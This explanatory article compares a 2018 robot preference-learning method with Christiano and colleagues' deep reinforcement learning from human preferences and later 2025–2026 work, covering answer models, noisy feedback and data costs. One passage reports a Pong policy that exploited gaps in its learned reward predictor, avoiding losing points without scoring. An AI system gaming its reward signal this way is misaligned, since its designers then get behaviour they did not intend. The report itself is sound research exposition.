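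Both systems already have a test for whether the robot has reached its goal. Unlike the 2018 method, they use preferences to make learning from that test more stable. Their results do not show that a person could teach such a hierarchy with a reasonable number of answers.

Yan and Lipton study human feedback more directly, but only in theory, in *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They assume a person can reliably judge short pieces of work but not the whole. In one example, the upper level chooses the arguments for an essay and the lower level writes each one out. If the essay has 20 arguments of 200 words each, the person would judge either the list of arguments or a single 200-word passage, rather than all 4,000 words at once.

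Numerical scores for the short passages can provably be enough to train both levels. Comparisons may not be enough, because comparing two versions of the same argument does not show whether a different argument would have been better. The person may therefore also have to compare outlines, either as the system would currently write them or as they would turn out if written perfectly. Imagining perfect writing is easier for the person but can require much more feedback. Halving the part of the error that depends on passage comparisons then takes about 16 times as many of them, compared with four times as many when the person judges the system's current ability.

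The 2018 method avoids this problem because its rollouts are short enough to compare in full, and comparisons across options help put pinch and power grasps on the same scale.

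## How the method compares with deep reinforcement learning from human preferences

In June 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues from OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a much larger demonstration of learning from preferences. They used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network serves as the policy, to train simulated robots and agents that play Atari games from people's comparisons of short video clips. Pinsler and colleagues submitted their paper three months later. They cite the earlier work among methods that need too many rollouts for a physical robot, and their own method does not extend it.

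The two papers build on some of the same earlier work. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind write that they follow the basic approach of two papers from 2012 and 2014 by Riad Akrour and others, and Akrour is the second author of the 2018 paper. Those earlier papers relied on comparisons of whole trajectories in small tasks and assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of hand-written features. Christiano and colleagues also chose their questions in a similar way to Daniel and colleagues' 2014 paper on ratings, which Jan Peters co-wrote. The main contribution of Christiano's group was to make the approach work for simulated bodies with dozens of degrees of freedom and for games with no hand-written features.

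### Learning from short clips

In Christiano and colleagues' system, three processes run side by side:

1. The policy acts in the simulator, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the predicted reward.
2. The system cuts clips of one to two seconds from the resulting trajectories and shows a person two at a time. The person picks the better one, calls it a tie, or says that the clips cannot be compared.
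3. A second neural network, the reward predictor, learns from all the usable answers so far to assign a reward to every step. The policy then trains on the updated rewards.

To connect step rewards with answers, the system adds up the predicted rewards in each clip. If the totals are R₁ and R₂, then

P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

This is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, and Elo chess ratings work in much the same way. The model gives a 0.73 probability that the person chooses clip 1 if it is better by 1, and 0.95 if it is better by 3.

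In deep reinforcement learning from human preferences, people have to keep comparing behaviors throughout training. When they gave all their answers at the start, the policy sometimes exploited gaps in what the reward predictor had learned. In the table-tennis game Pong, the policy learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played endless identical rallies. Pinsler and colleagues' method can also collect preferences after any rollout, so it can use the same safeguard.

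### Where the designs differ

Short clips suit a walking robot, because almost any second of walking shows whether the gait is good. They suit grasping less well, since a clip of the hand approaching a mug does not show whether the mug stayed in the hand. Pinsler and colleagues therefore base each answer on the outcome of a whole rollout. But clips are much quicker to judge. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's earlier work on whole trajectories, using less than ten times as much human time.

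A comparison of clips also gives information only about the total reward in each. If a clip contains a good step and a bad one, the predictor has to learn from other clips which was which. The 2018 method avoids this problem because the robot chooses its motion parameters once per rollout and receives one reward for the outcome. This design also means that it cannot learn to correct a movement halfway through.

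The inputs to the reward models differ even more. For Atari, the predictor received four successive screen images, or 28,224 pixel values, whereas the reward model for ball throwing received two numbers describing the outcome of a throw. A network given the full screen can learn a preference that the designer did not foresee, but it needs many more answers to do so. The contrast is weaker for the simulated robots, where the true rewards were simple quadratic functions of the network's inputs.

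To choose questions, Christiano and colleagues trained three reward predictors on different random samples of the answers. The system drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and showed the person the pairs on which the predictors disagreed most. A fixed schedule determined how many questions to ask. In Pinsler and colleagues' 2018 method, the pair is fixed, and the system uses the expected information gain to decide whether to ask about it. Christiano and colleagues call their rule a crude approximation and would ideally have used the expected value of the information. Pinsler and colleagues' rule is closer to this ideal, although it considers only the reward model.

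Christiano and colleagues used a single policy that selects every action, without options or ready-made movements. Such a policy can learn behaviour that would be hard to reduce to ten motion parameters, but it has to learn basic coordination by trial and error.

### What a careless answer does

Christiano and colleagues assume that 10% of answers are random, because people sometimes press the wrong key even when one clip is plainly better. The probability of choosing clip 1 is then 0.05 plus 0.9 times the Bradley-Terry value, so it never exceeds 0.95. The Thurstone model in the 2018 paper doesn't allow for such mistakes, and its probability approaches 1 as the gap grows.

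Suppose that one outcome is better by 6, with σ = 1 in the Thurstone model, and the person picks the worse one by mistake. Fitting penalises each answer by the negative logarithm of its probability:

| Answer model | Probability of the mistake | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Thurstone | about 1 in 90,000 | 11.4 |
| Bradley-Terry | about 1 in 400 | 6.0 |
| Bradley-Terry with 10% random answers | about 1 in 19 | 3.0 |

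The allowance keeps the penalty for a mistaken answer from rising much above 3, however obvious the mistake. The Thurstone model has no such allowance, so it may shrink a real difference between two outcomes to fit one mistaken answer. This matters most when there are only 10 to 60 answers, as in the ball-throwing task, because there are few other answers to outweigh the mistake. A larger σ would reduce this effect, but the model would then learn less from careful answers too.

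The 2018 experiments could not reveal this weakness, because the program would have made a mistake of this size only about once in 90,000 such comparisons.

### What people taught the larger system

With 700 answers, Christiano and colleagues' method nearly matched training with the true reward on eight simulated robot tasks. On most tasks, answers from people were between half as useful and just as useful as synthetic feedback. They were more useful than synthetic feedback for Ant, a four-legged robot, because the instructions asked people to favour clips in which it stood upright. The human results come from a single run per task, and one of the researchers gave the feedback for two tasks.

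Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences had mixed results on seven Atari games, even with 5,500 human comparisons per game. In Enduro, a racing game, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the policy did better than one trained with the same algorithm on the game's score. In Qbert, the policy failed to complete the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

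The researchers also taught behaviours for which they had no reward formula. A simulated one-legged robot learned to backflip repeatedly from 900 human preference judgements, which took less than an hour to give. This is closer to the purpose of preference learning than any of the 2018 experiments.

Two further tests bear on questions that Pinsler and colleagues left open. In one, Christiano and colleagues used synthetic feedback to compare their query rule with random selection, and found that choosing queries by disagreement made learning worse on some tasks. A sensible measure of uncertainty therefore does not guarantee useful queries.

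"Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences" also tested replacing comparisons with exact numerical scores from the program. These scores were free of anchoring and drift, but they did not always work better than comparisons. On the simulated robots, comparisons worked much better, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that the network struggled to predict them. On Atari, neither was consistently better.

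### Millions of steps against hundreds of rollouts

Each Atari run in "Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences" lasted 50 million steps, or about 930 hours of play at 15 steps per second. The paper gives no total for the simulated robots, but the rate of questions halved only after two million steps, so training presumably took millions of steps there too. Pinsler and colleagues used 250 rollouts for grasping and up to 500 for throwing. If a rollout took 30 seconds on a real arm, 500 would take just over four hours.

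Christiano and colleagues had little reason to limit the number of training steps. They estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing, while 5,000 human answers cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Steps on a physical robot cost far more than simulated ones.

These figures do not show that the 2018 method learns better. A step is a single action lasting a fraction of a second, whereas a rollout is a complete movement. Pinsler and colleagues' robot also had more help from its designers, who supplied ready-made movements, hand-written outcomes and, for grasping, demonstrations. Christiano and colleagues' policies started from random behaviour and had to learn tasks such as walking, which require constant adjustment. The numbers of answers are also hard to compare, because people took three to five seconds to judge a pair of clips, while a program answered every question in the 2018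 experiments. Neither group ran both methods on the same task.

### Preference learning for robots in 2025 and 2026

Much of the later work on robots has kept Christiano and colleagues' combination of clips and neural networks while trying to reduce both burdens. One way, used in *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025), is to start with a simple reward formula, such as one for moving the hand closer to the object, and train a neural network to correct it using comparisons.

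The method trained a policy in simulation to pick up a block and carry it to a target, and the policy then ran unchanged on a physical arm. After 600,000 simulated steps, the policy succeeded in 85% of real attempts, while PEBBLE, the 2021 system the method builds on, never succeeded. A program gave all the preference judgments, about 6,000 by step 600,000 according to the training schedule.

Cao and colleagues also tested how mistaken answers affected learning on a simulated button-pressing task. With 10% of the answers wrong, the robot succeeded 99% of the time with a hand-written starting reward and 16% without one. With 15% wrong, success fell to 46% and 2%. In a separate test, five volunteers gave 400 answers about opening a window, and the robot again learned faster than with PEBBLE. However, the volunteers saw a total reward above each clip, which an ordinary teacher would not have.

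Another approach is to choose more informative clips to compare. In *SENIOR*, Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025) select clips in which the robot's hand moves a lot and in clearly different directions. They reason that the reward model's predictions may be uncertain for a clip of a nearly motionless arm, even though comparing that clip would provide little information about the task. The system also gives the robot a bonus for exploring promising states it has rarely visited. *SENIOR* averaged a 97% success rate on six simulated tasks, compared with 54% for the method it extended. Ni and colleagues argue that people would find the selected pairs easier to compare, but this remains untested because the comparisons were made by a program that could judge any pair perfectly.

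*PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) addresses the uncertainty about which step in a clip deserves the credit. It gives each whole clip a weight that rises exponentially with its estimated quality, then trains the policy to imitate the clips with the highest weights. The weight calculation comes from REPS, the method Pinsler and colleagues (2018) used to train their lower-level policies.

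With 500 synthetic answers, PAWS succeeded 78% of the time on ten simulated tasks, compared with 67% when the same learned model weighted each action separately. Ten people gave 50 answers each on two tasks, and the resulting policies succeeded 86% of the time at opening a door and 56% at pressing a button. PAWS needs no new rollouts during learning, but it does need a stored collection of attempts, so someone must run rollouts beforehand. Taranovic and colleagues generated theirs with policies already trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

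*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a person teaching a physical robot. People watched two complete attempts by a real arm and judged them on several criteria separately, such as speed and smoothness. In the task of putting toast on a plate, they named the criteria themselves. One attempt might use the spatula but drop the toast, while another might succeed by picking it up with the gripper, which is unhygienic. It is hard to judge which of these attempts is better overall, and hard to learn from that judgment.

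Across four tasks, the robot succeeded 75% of the time, but only 34% of the time with overall verdicts alone, even when people judged many more pairs to make up for giving one answer per pair. The criteria partly replace Pinsler and colleagues' hand-written outcome function. Someone still has to choose the criteria, but a pretrained vision-language model learns to measure them from video.

The two costs per task compare as follows:

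| Method | Answers | Source of answers | Robot experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinsler and colleagues, ball throwing | about 10 to 60 | Program | 200 simulated rollouts |
| Christiano and colleagues, simulated robots | 700 | People | Probably millions of simulated steps |
| Ni and colleagues | 250 to 1,000 | Program | 1 million simulated steps |
| Taranovic and colleagues | 50 or 500 | Mostly a program | Stored attempts only |
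| Torne and colleagues | 239 to 325 pairs, with several answers each | People | 128 to 400 real rollouts and up to 148 demonstrations |

Torne and colleagues thus needed about as many rollouts as the 2018 method, but they worked on a real robot and used cameras instead of hand-written outcomes. They could do so because their policy and reward model had already learned from large amounts of other data. Human corrections can also save robot time. PACT, described in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), combines preferences with human interventions during training. Starting from 20 demonstrations per task, it learned five tasks on a physical arm in an average of 63 minutes each, compared with 81 for an earlier intervention method.

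Pinsler and colleagues suggested in 2018 that the outcome representation could be learned, and Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) do something similar in *PrefO2O*. They train a network to compress each clip into a short list of numbers that is comparable across tasks. The robot can then learn a related new task without any further human answers. Unlike the 2018 proposal, this approach needs preference labels from earlier tasks.

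The papers on residual rewards, SENIOR, PAWS and freeform preferences all cite Christiano and colleagues, but none cites the 2018 paper, so there is no evidence that it was the source of the ideas they share with it. For PAWS, the common source is clearly the original 2010 work on REPS, which Jan Peters co-wrote and both methods build on.
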